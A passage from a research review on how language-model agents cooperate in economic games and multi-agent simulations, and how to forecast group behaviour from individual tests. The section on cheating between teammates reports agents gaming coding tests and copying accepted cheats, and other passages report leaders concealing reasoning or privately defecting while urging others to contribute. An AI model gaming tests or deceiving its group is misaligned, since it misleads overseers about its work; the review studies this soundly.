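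Reasoning models can be very cooperative when helping doesn't lower their own payoff. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's 200 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, but it was among the best cooperators in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a harmony game, where even a selfish player does best by cooperating. These reasoning models cooperated every time, unlike the non-reasoning models. In the study's main game, they responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than the non-reasoning models did.

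Reasoning may make a model's cooperation depend more on whether cooperating raises its own payoff. That would explain why reasoning models often defect in one-shot dilemmas but cooperate in harmony games. It would not explain why o3 did much worse than o3-mini in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where helping did not lower the helper's payoff. The newer studies changed the games and prompts along with the models, so none of them directly replicates Li and Shirado's experiment.

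## When the preference is written into the prompt

In most of the experiments so far, nobody told the models what to value. In other studies, the prompt gives the model a preference, such as an SVO angle. Models usually play more or less as instructed, but this mostly shows that they can follow an instruction, not that SVO predicts how they behave in groups.

### Why an assigned preference is different

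A measured preference comes from choices a model makes without being told what to value. A score from one conversation predicts the model's behavior in another only if something about the model carries over. An assigned preference doesn't have to carry over, because the instruction is still in the prompt when the group game starts.

Suppose that, by default, a model splits money evenly in a dictator game but contributes nothing to a shared pot. If we tell it to be selfish, it gives nothing in either task, and if we tell it to be generous, it gives freely in both. Its dictator giving predicts its contributions perfectly across the two instructions. Without an instruction, though, we would wrongly predict from its even split that it would contribute to the pot.

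Saponara and colleagues both assigned and measured SVO angles in the same eight models, using the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game. Assigned angles changed play in the expected direction, but the angles measured without an instruction had no detectable relation to how long the models kept the game going by default. This is weak evidence against the slider, because eight models are too few to reveal a modest correlation. Still, the effect of the assigned angles clearly didn't depend on the measured ones being informative. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, persona prompts likewise changed play in three dilemmas, although preferences estimated from elicitation tasks didn't consistently predict that play.

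The prompts in these studies leave the model little to work out. In one version of the centipede prompt, the researchers listed six slider choices, gave the resulting angle and category, and told the model twice to act accordingly. In Port of Mars, the colony game, Slumbers and colleagues included a personality in every prompt and asked players to consider their traits when deciding how much to spend on the colony.

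Stating a preference outright in the prompt may have more effect than including a measured profile, such as a record of past answers. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) compared telling models that they greatly valued something, such as power, with showing them a completed values questionnaire. Each method was scored on how closely the resulting links between values and behaviour matched those in people. Direct statements averaged 59.0 out of 100 and completed questionnaires 41.5. These results came from questionnaires rather than group play.

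### How much assigned orientations change play

In Port of Mars, each of five players gets 10 coins a round to spend on the colony's health or on personal goals that earn points. Health starts at 100 and falls by 25 every round, and everyone loses if it reaches zero. Slumbers and colleagues ran nine-round games with Gemini 1.5 Flash, giving the players angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°.

The −15° player spent about 3 coins a round on health, compared with 7 for the 60° player, and finished with more points (10 against 4). When players could gain points by damaging the colony, the −15° player did so 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the 60° player.

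In the centipede game, the pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. The player whose turn it is either passes or ends the game by taking 75% of the pot and leaving the other player 25%. If the players pass on all six turns, they each get nothing in the "zero-end" version and 140 points in the "fair-end" version. In either version, a selfish player who reasons backwards from the last turn would take the 75% on the first turn.

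Saponara and colleagues gave the models 56 SVO profiles from people who had played the game. The table shows how often the models took the pot when assigned an SVO angle of 8° (always taking the most for oneself) or 37° (always choosing the most equal split). The percentages come from curves the researchers fitted to all eight models' choices.

| Turn | Taker gets, other gets | Zero-end: 8°, 37° | Fair-end: 8°, 37° |
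|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 10 | 28%, 14% | 26%, 12% |
| 2 | 60, 20 | 55%, 36% | 52%, 24% |
| 3 | 90, 30 | 74%, 50% | 70%, 35% |
| 4 | 120, 40 | 64%, 58% | 54%, 39% |
| 5 | 150, 50 | 85%, 76% | 75%, 44% |
| 6 | 180, 60 | 90%, 93% | 54%, 33% |

At every turn except the last one of the zero-end game, the higher angle made models less likely to take the pot. That exception makes sense because passing there leaves both players with nothing. The differences add up over a game, so if both players followed the fair-end rates, about 10% of games would reach the even split at 37° and less than 1% at 8°. These games are hypothetical, because the researchers asked for each choice separately and told the model that everyone had passed so far.

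In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) assigned orientations only to leaders and gave the other agents neutral prompts. Their simulation builds on GovSim's fishery, but the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3. Eight agents fish for up to six cycles. The leader proposes a policy before each harvest. Afterwards, only the leader sees everyone's catch, and it reports to the group.

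The table shows results for groups with one permanent leader and a prompt that encouraged honesty. The first number is the leader's average catch per cycle in tons, and the second is the percentage of ten runs that lasted all six cycles.

| Leader | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 3.0, 80% | 2.1, 90% | 4.3, 100% |
| Prosocial | 4.9, 90% | 3.9, 100% | 5.1, 100% |
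| Individualistic | 9.1, 40% | 9.2, 40% | 5.4, 90% |
| Competitive | 34.7, 0% | 49.0, 0% | 64.5, 0% |
| No leader | n/a, 0% | n/a, 30% | n/a, 90% |

With average regrowth, each agent can sustainably take 6.25 tons from a full lake. The leaders' catches followed the expected order in all three models, and competitive leaders took so much that the lake nearly always collapsed in the first cycle.

### Where the orientation didn't show

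The effect of the assigned orientation on how much Gemini's leaders caught depended on a separate instruction about honesty. When the prompt encouraged honesty, individualistic leaders caught hardly more than prosocial ones. When it allowed agents to conceal their reasoning and manipulate information, individualistic leaders caught 15.3 tons and prosocial ones 4.4.

Competitive agents also took much less in groups that elected a leader each cycle. With one candidate of each type and the honest prompt, Gemini's competitive candidate caught 9.1 tons per cycle, compared with 64.5 as permanent leader. Part of this drop comes from how the averages are calculated, because the permanent leader's average covers only one harvest from a full lake. Competitive candidates also won few votes, so they usually fished under someone else's policy.

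In Port of Mars, the colony survived in 81% of games, a higher rate than in recent studies of people. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the SVO prompt may not fully override the model's prosocial default, or that the regular planning meetings helped. Without the meetings, the survival rate fell to 71%.

However, self-interest could explain the −15° player's spending without a prosocial default. To survive nine rounds, the players need to spend roughly 3 coins each per round even if no random events damage the colony. The −15° player spent about that much, and a selfish player has good reason to do so because it loses everything if the colony dies.

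*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of models cooperating despite their personas. The researchers gave four small models 20 life stories, including one about a car salesman who always thinks of his own gain. The agents played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in Portuguese against GPT-4.1 mini. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 cooperated in every round of most sessions, and both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds overall. But the partner was usually cooperative too, and a life story is a less direct instruction than an SVO category, so these models might still follow a direct instruction to be selfish.

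An assigned trait can also have too much effect. Slumbers and colleagues gave language models descriptions of four cultural types from an earlier study of people playing Port of Mars. People of all four types spent similar amounts on health, with averages from 47.5 to 52.5, but the models' averages ranged from 13 to 34. The size of the effect of assigning a trait is therefore a poor guide to how strongly a measured trait would predict behaviour.

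Even when assigned angles made models more like people, the match was often poor. In the centipede game, assigning angles reduced the average error in the rate of taking the pot by 25% in the zero-end version and 36% in the fair-end version. The largest reduction was about 70%. But a player choosing at random still resembled people more closely than six of the eight models did in the zero-end version, and three in the fair-end version. The best match in the fair-end version came from GPT-5.4 Mini, which almost always got one of the basic questions about the payoffs wrong.

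### When more altruism makes a group worse off

When the prompt allowed deception, GPT-4.1's altruistic leaders kept all ten groups going for six cycles. But these groups caught only 102.9 tons in total, or about 17 tons per cycle, when the lake could have supplied around 50 per cycle. Competitive leaders' groups caught almost as much, 100 tons, by emptying the lake in the first cycle. Prosocial leaders' groups caught 165.7 tons, although only 70% of them lasted. In the company with six agents, extreme altruism could similarly leave much of the budget unspent and most of the work undone.

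In Port of Mars, groups survived less often as their leader's assigned angle increased. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders persuaded others to contribute to the colony's health, while altruistic leaders were already giving nearly all they could. In one example, the −15° leader told the group that the colony came first, then privately planned to contribute very little. A single model call wrote each meeting's whole conversation with every player's personality in the prompt, so this is weak evidence about persuasion between separate agents.

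Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, used instructions that could change during the game. Ten villagers shared a lake and had to eat a fixed amount of fish every round. Each started with either an altruistic strategy, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as taking as much as possible before others did. After each round, the villagers could rewrite their own strategies and vote on a shared policy. A run ended when the lake collapsed, a villager starved or 50 rounds had passed.

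The lake could replace at most 15 fish a round in the harsh setting and 45 in the rich one. In the harsh setting, groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer when they started out altruistic, while smaller models' groups collapsed early either way. In the rich setting, smaller models' groups often lasted longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved.

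Simple rule-based agents showed a similar reversal, so the effect probably has more to do with the lake than with language models. Restraint prevents a collapse when fish are scarce but can cause needless hunger when they are plentiful.

The starting strategy explained only about 2% of the variation in survival time in each setting, while the choice of model explained 28% in the rich setting. The effect of the starting strategy differed reliably between models only in the harsh setting, so there is only weak evidence that a selfish start particularly suits smaller models in the rich one.

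### What an evaluator can infer

If the company plans to write an orientation into its agents' prompts, these studies give it some reason to expect prosocial agents to take less than individualistic ones with the same model and rules. It should test several orientations in the full prompt it will deploy and choose the one that gives the best group result, which may not be the most altruistic. It should test again if it changes the model or the rest of the prompt.

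Results with an assigned orientation are much less useful for predicting what a model does without one. When Faulkner and colleagues gave groups a prosocial leader and the honest prompt, 90% to 100% of the groups lasted six cycles with every model. Without a leader, the survival rate was 0% for GPT-4o, 30% for GPT-4.1 and 90% for Gemini. Removing the leader also removed its policies and reports, so the missing orientation can't explain all of this difference.

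*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using a game with one cooperative equilibrium and one that ends in a tragedy of the commons. With personas, over 99% of the equilibria the models reached were cooperative. When the researchers removed the personas and showed the models the payoffs, the tragedy accounted for 88.6% of equilibria for Qwen 32B and 39.6% for Qwen 7B, but none for Llama 8B or Mistral 7B. Testing only with personas would have shown almost no difference between these models.

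## When partners, roles or group size change

Most of the groups so far contained copies of a single model, but the company's six agents might come from several developers. A forecast based on copies can then fail for three reasons. A model may follow a fixed habit that works only when every agent shares it. It may change its behavior when its partners act differently from its copies. The rules may also turn one agent's small shortfall into a loss for the whole group.

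### Giving when nothing is at stake

All three problems appeared in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which tested five production language models in the collective-risk game. It kept the rules of the original human experiment, with six players, 40 units each and a target of 120 over ten rounds. Of the 3,950 games, 1,450 were self-play, 1,000 put one model with five scripted partners, and 1,500 put two models in the same group.

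A fair share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone gives a fair share, each player keeps 20. If nobody gives anything and the risk is p, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average. These amounts are equal when the risk is 50%. A group therefore maximizes its average earnings by giving nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 120 units when it is above 50%.

The table shows the average amount each player gave in self-play at three of the eleven risk levels, and how often the groups reached 120 across all eleven. The last column shows how often the model correctly answered a question about which strategy would earn more.

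| Model | Given at 0% risk | At 10% | At 90% | Reached 120 | Question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 84% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 46% |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | n/a | n/a |

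Four of the models gave about a fair share at every risk level above zero. People respond much more to the risk. In the original experiment, no human group reached the target at 10% risk, while about half did at 90%.

The results at zero risk are the most informative. Nobody's savings are in danger and the pool is never paid out, so giving costs the player and helps no one. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still gave about as much as at other risk levels, which neither generosity nor fear of a loss can explain. An evaluator who watched only the games at 90% risk might have credited Gemini with concern for the group, when it may just have been dividing 120 by six.

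The prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target, which might have encouraged giving. But most models still gave at zero risk when the researchers used neutral wording. Their behaviour changed when the researchers added that only their own final cash mattered. At zero risk, this cut Claude's giving from 18.0 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. At 10% risk, both still gave about 20. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted its giving to the size of the risk, giving 7.7 at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

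The payoff question compared giving 2 units every round and reaching the target with giving nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. But the agents that answered gave about the same amount at both risk levels, averaging 20.1 units at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%. Qwen always answered that giving nothing would earn more, but then gave 18 units.

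Caution might explain the gap, because the question was about average earnings and a very cautious player might accept lower earnings to avoid losing everything. But caution can't explain giving at zero risk, when there is no such loss to avoid. As in SovSim, a model's correct answer about payoffs was poor evidence of what it would do.

### Playing with scripted partners

Huynh and colleagues then grouped each model with five scripted partners. Depending on the game, all five always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's average. The models weren't told about the scripts but could see every earlier move.

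If the partners always give 0, the pool can't exceed 40. If they always give 4, they reach 120 in six rounds without the model's help. In both cases, the model earns most by giving nothing. If the partners always give 2, or copy the group, the model earns most by giving nothing when the risk is below 50% and by giving a total of 20 when it is above 50%.

Giving 20 was a best response in 300 of the 1,000 games, and the models gave 20 in 186 of those. In the other 700, the best response was to give nothing, but no model did so, which means the models played a best response only when it matched their usual behaviour.

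This standard is a little harsh, since a model that doesn't know its partners are scripted may reasonably give something early to see how they respond. It is fairer to measure what the model gives once the outcome is settled, when the pool has already reached 120 or no longer can. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave almost nothing after that point. Qwen gave another 12.1 units when its partners gave nothing and 8.1 when they gave 4, while Grok gave 11.1 and 16.2 in the same two cases. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of this waste may come from poor arithmetic.

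The models gave different amounts depending on how their partners behaved. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in giving across the three fixed scripts. The risk hardly affected how much these models gave. It explained at most 5% of the variation, even counting its interaction with the partners' behaviour, whereas it would have explained half for a player who always played the best response.

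### One missing payment

In self-play, Qwen's groups almost never reached the target because 95% of its agents gave nothing in the last round. For the first nine rounds, they had given 2 units in nearly every decision, which usually brought the pool to 108. If every agent had repeated its previous move in the last round, all 110 games would have succeeded.

If one agent with this habit joins five that each give exactly 20, the total is 118 instead of the required 120, and all the savings are at risk. At 90% risk, the five agents' expected earnings fall from 20 each to 2. The sixth saves 2 units by skipping its last payment, but its expected earnings fall from 20 to 2.2. The group's expected savings drop from 120 to 12.2 because contributions fell less than 2% short.

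Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups with five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games (37%). Averaging the two models' success rates in self-play, weighted by the number of agents, would have predicted 83%.

Adding up the models' average contributions would have given a better forecast. Five Gemini agents at 20.0 and one Qwen agent at 18.4 contribute 118.4, just short of the target. Five Claude agents at about 21 and the same Qwen agent contribute more than 123, and groups like this usually made up for Qwen's shortfall. Claude's slight extra contribution is wasted in a group of its own copies, but in a mixed group it can cover another agent's shortfall.

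Adding up models' average contributions fails as a forecast when partners affect how much a model gives. When five of the six agents were Grok, which gives far more than its share, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units. Claude and Gemini also gave less than 20 units, because they stopped once the pool was full. A forecast based on their self-play would have overestimated all three.

These results come from one game, played in English ten times for each combination of models, group make-up and risk level, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Between 41% and 100% of Qwen's agents gave nothing in the last round, depending on the version of the prompt. When the researchers deleted two phrases hinting at an equal split, Qwen's groups reached the target every time, but they gave so much that their expected earnings fell by half.

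### Being told that a partner is a copy

A model may play differently depending on what it is told about its partner, even when the partner's moves stay the same. In Long and Teplica's two-player games, some prompts told the model it was playing "another AI agent", and others falsely told it that it was playing a copy of itself. GPT-4o was actually playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3 235B.

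With the original prompts, when both players were told to put their own payoff first, all four models gave 2 to 3.3 points more out of 10 if each was also told it was playing itself. For every model except Llama, gaps of 2 to 3 points between the two descriptions of the opponent appeared in the first round. The models hadn't yet seen any moves, so the description must have changed what they expected or treated as appropriate.

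One possible reason is that a selfish player should cooperate if it expects its copy to make the same choice. Each point a player contributes returns 0.8 points to that player, or 1.6 if the copy contributes a point too. Models did occasionally mention that both players had similar reasoning abilities. But expecting the same choice doesn't explain why models that put collective welfare first usually gave less to a supposed copy.

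The original prompts also repeated the partner's name every round, and Claude sometimes commented on these reminders as if they were a hint. This may help explain why the effect mostly disappeared when the prompts were reworded and the reminders were removed.

Long and Teplica also ran games with four real copies of each model, using the reworded prompts. When instructed to prioritise the group, Claude contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round if told that the other players were copies, whereas in the two-player games it had contributed slightly less. When instructed to be selfish, Llama stopped contributing sooner if told that the others were copies, while Qwen contributed more. None of GPT-4o's differences was statistically significant.

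These effects are too inconsistent for us to correct a forecast by adding or subtracting a fixed amount for familiar partners. If the company's prompt will name the other agents' models, the test prompt should name them too.

### Larger groups

To avoid the expense of running hundreds of language models through repeated games, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked models to write strategies instead of choosing each move. Told to be either collective-minded or selfish, a model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, instruction and game, and ran them in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 for 20 rounds.

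In the common-pool game, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's programs did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of collective and selfish programs. In groups of 64, even a group of only collective programs scored just 50%, where 0% is the worst possible total payoff and 100% the best. The stock increased in proportion to the number of players, so greater scarcity can't explain the drop. Collective programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every group size. A test with four players would not have revealed this difference, the most important one between the three models.

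More cooperation didn't always help. In Willis and colleagues' version of the collective-risk game, the group needs only half its members to contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. The programs did best when about half of them were collective, because groups with more collective programs contributed too much.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instruction of someone earning more. The table shows the results when the users' agents played in groups of 4 or 64.

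| Game | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The likely reason is that small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, which then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half the agents are collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, but almost never in groups of 64. The results depend on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings. The programs were explicitly instructed what to value and couldn't communicate, so the results are weak evidence of how unprompted agents would behave in a large group that can talk.

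Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation with the payoffs from their mixed groups, but a larger population had a different effect. Within any one group, all players face the same risk, so whoever gives less earns more. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen, the model that gave least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, such populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. When 30 agents mixed randomly in groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini at both 50% and 90% risk.

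The two simulations are compatible because Willis and colleagues increased the number of agents sharing each resource in a fixed population, while Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six agents and increased the number of agents that groups were drawn from. A company that wants to replace agents over time should therefore compare them across many groups. If it keeps the highest earner in one group, it may select the agent that contributes least.

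### Conventions are coordination, not generosity

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), two agents at a time each chose one of two words, such as "her" or "his". Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Because their payoffs were always the same, the agents had no reason to be selfish or generous, so the results concern coordination and don't directly measure social preference. They are relevant here because the researchers could compare a model's first choice, before any interaction, with the word that a whole population settled on.

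Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The researchers used token probabilities, as in the slider method, to calculate how likely the model was to choose each word given every possible memory, and then simulated the population from the results. They tested four models and eleven word pairs.

In groups of 24 agents, a slight individual leaning sometimes became a much stronger group preference. In other cases, agents with no initial leaning reliably settled on one word, or the group chose the word its members had initially disfavoured. All four models showed nearly the same individual tendencies on "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

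Group size also affected which word the agents chose. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time. The figure rose to 72% with 10 agents, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. Llama individually preferred "straight" to "gay", as did groups of five, but groups of six or more preferred "gay".

A model's first choice can't reveal these effects because its memory is still empty. Suppose a model is at first equally likely to choose either of two words but, after a failed match, is more likely to switch to the second word than to the first. Over many meetings, the second word will tend to win. Flint and colleagues compared their results with a standard mathematical model in which each agent has a fixed leaning. The mathematical model reproduced the strengthening of existing preferences but not the new or reversed ones, so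 those must come from how the language models responded to their memories.

The same could happen with contributions to a shared pot, since the first contribution doesn't show how a model responds to later ones. But players' interests conflict when they contribute to a shared pot, so we can't assume the effects would have the same size or direction. Flint and colleagues also tested only populations of a single model.

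### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found an even larger effect of other agents' behaviour. The experiments concern rule-breaking, which isn't a social preference either, but they show that testing an agent alone can give very misleading results.

Agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass a test and told agents to report any problem they couldn't solve. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated by writing such code 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' previous code, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. After seeing a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

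These figures come from live teams, where agents exposed to cheating might also have had problems that were more tempting to cheat on. Vaid therefore ran further experiments, planting a cheat in the record and varying one detail at a time. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 96% of agents cheated. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced this to 68%. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

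Agents may take a cheat in the record as permission, or they may learn from it how to pass the test. The label clearly matters, which supports the first explanation. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, so learning the method from the example probably contributed.

The low rate of cheating among lone agents also depended on the prompt. When Vaid told them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. The team instructions included the same statement, so having teammates doesn't explain all of the difference between 7% and 94%.

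Models also differed greatly in how they reacted to an accepted cheat. When they could see one, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Tests of lone agents would have made GPT-4.1 look safer than GPT-5.6 Terra, but GPT-4.1 cheated more often once they saw a cheat.

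Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours without labels. One agent was set to cheat every round. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

### Telling the causes apart

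When a forecast fails, a tester can find out why by changing one thing at a time. To check whether a model gives out of habit, they can remove the reason to give, as Huynh and colleagues did by setting the risk to zero. If the model keeps giving, its contributions elsewhere aren't good evidence of concern for the group.

To test whether a model reacts to other players, the tester keeps the model and rules the same and changes only what the others do, using scripted players or a planted record of their moves. Neighbouring agents may behave alike because they share the same leaning, so similar behaviour alone isn't enough to show a reaction. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) offers a method from statistical physics for separating such leanings from conformity among identical agents on a grid.

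Researchers can often calculate the effect of a threshold from games already played. Qwen took part in 323 mixed games that missed the target. Huynh and colleagues replaced its zeros in the last round with 2s, left every other move unchanged, and found that 92% of these games would have reached the target. The other agents could not have responded to the extra payments, because the game ended after that round. The same calculation would be much less reliable for round four, since the other agents might have given less in the remaining six rounds.

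Roles need a separate check, since GPT-5's groups in SovSim survived when it was a boss but collapsed when it was a king.

For agents with equal roles, the company can start with six copies of one model and replace one agent at a time. With three candidate models, a group of six can have 28 different make-ups, so testing them all would be slow. Testing one copy of each model with five copies of each other model takes only six combinations, and would have exposed the problem with Gemini and Qwen. These tests can't predict how every other mixture will behave. To predict that, the company would need to know how each model responds to a range of behaviour by others.

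## Measuring how a model responds to others

A tester can ask a model many times what it would do for each way the others might behave, instead of giving it a single score. The answers form a response function, which gives the size or probability of an agent's action for each of those behaviours. The tester can then simulate a group by drawing each agent's next move from these answers, without running the model again. Such simulations have predicted some group results very accurately, but only where the tester had varied everything the agents were responding to.

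Suppose two models each contribute 6 of 10 tokens in a one-shot public goods game. The first is fixed and always contributes 6. The second is responsive. It opens with 6, then contributes 0.8 times the others' average contribution in the previous round. The table shows one agent's contributions in different groups of six.

| Agent and its five partners | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Total |
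|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with five fixed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Responsive, with five fixed | 6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 49 |
| Responsive, with one fixed and four responsive | 6 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Responsive, with five responsive | 6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 27 |

A one-shot test can't distinguish these models, although one gives more than twice as much as the other over ten rounds of self-play. Self-play alone isn't enough to predict how a model plays in mixed groups either, because the responsive agent's contribution in round ten ranges from 0.8 to 4.8 depending on its partners. The two models' response functions predict the results in every row of the table and for any other mixture of the two models.

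Small measurement errors also build up over the rounds. If the responsive model's true figure were 0.9 instead of 0.8, it would still be giving 2.3 tokens in round ten of self-play, nearly three times as much as at 0.8.

### The strategy method

Economists have for decades measured people's response functions with the strategy method, in which each person states what they would do in every situation that might arise. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, applied it to a one-shot public goods game with 44 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member. The students first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table with what they would contribute for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20.

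Both decisions could affect the students' earnings. In each group, three members gave their ordinary contributions, and the fourth, chosen at random, gave whatever their table listed for the average of those three. A selfish student should therefore have entered zero in all 21 rows.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, and about 30% entered zero whatever the others gave. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. This group's ordinary contributions averaged 9.0 tokens, close to the conditional cooperators' 8.4, so a one-shot test would hardly have distinguished the two types, even though they respond to a generous group in opposite ways.

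Most conditional cooperators gave a little less than the others did. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that this could explain why contributions usually decline in repeated games, since each round's contributions would fall short of the last. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested the idea on 140 students, who filled in the table and also played ten rounds with changing partners. The average response was

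contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average.

If everyone responds this way to the previous round, contributions that start at 8 tokens fall to 4.4 in the second round and 2.8 in the third, then settle at about 1.7. Contributions can therefore decline even without free-riders. If everyone exactly matched the others' contributions, they would stay at 8.

The tables were less accurate about individuals. A student's average contribution in the table correlated at .40 with their average over the ten rounds, somewhat higher than the .28 that Thielmann and colleagues found between SVO and behaviour in social dilemmas. In the live game, students gave more than their tables predicted, especially in the early rounds. Students who filled in the table after the ten rounds gave much the same answers as those who did so before, so the answers seem fairly stable, even though they can differ from what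 students do in the game.

### Giving the table to language models

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) used the strategy method on Qwen 2.5 models. Teo described a ten-round public goods game with the same payoffs in the prompt and asked the model how much it would contribute if the other three players each contributed a stated amount. Teo asked 20 times about each of 11 amounts from 0 to 20.

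Larger models responded more strongly to what the others contributed. For each extra token from the others, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an extra 0.12 to 0.23 tokens, depending on the temperature. The 32-billion-parameter model gave an extra 0.47 to 0.70, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that Teo cites for human conditional cooperators.

The larger models' contributions didn't decline over repeated rounds as people's do, though these slopes might suggest they would. When Teo ran the ten-round game, the models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round at every model size, while people's fell by 0.91. Teo concludes that the models have a cooperative response but don't revise their play as the game goes on.

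The slope can't show whether the models were ignoring what happened, because the direction of change also depends on how much a model gives when the others give nothing. Suppose an agent contributes 5 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average. In self-play, it will settle at 12.5 tokens, since 5 + 0.6 × 12.5 = 12.5. If it starts at 10, its contributions will rise even though it responds to its partners every round. The students' average response has a lower slope, but their contributions fell because they gave so little when others gave nothing. Simulating the game from all 11 sets of answers would show whether the models were ignoring what happened.

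The slopes are also uncertain. For the model with 7 billion parameters, their standard errors were 0.16 to 0.18, so most weren't clearly different from zero. Because the prompt mentioned ten rounds, the model might also have given more to encourage the others. The original design ruled this out by having only one round. Mentioning ten rounds makes the answers harder to interpret as social preferences, but more suitable for forecasting a ten-round game.

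### Predicting a network of a thousand agents

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, carried out the whole procedure, from asking individual agents to predicting the behavior of large groups. Their agents, all copies of the small model Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a political post on a social network. The prompt showed the post and how many of the accounts the agent followed had already shared it. A few agents shared the post at the start, and the others decided again whenever more of the accounts they followed shared it.

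The researchers asked the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared. They used the proportion of yes answers as the probability of sharing. An agent may get several chances to share, so the probability that it has shared by the time m of its k contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)),

where f is the probability of saying yes on a single occasion. For example, if an agent says yes 20% of the time when one contact has shared and 50% when two have, it has a 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% chance of sharing by the second occasion.

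Baumann and Starnini then simulated networks of 1,000 agents by drawing each decision from the measured probabilities and compared the results with networks in which the language model made every decision. The simulations closely matched how far the posts spread. They also predicted how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach at least half the network. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

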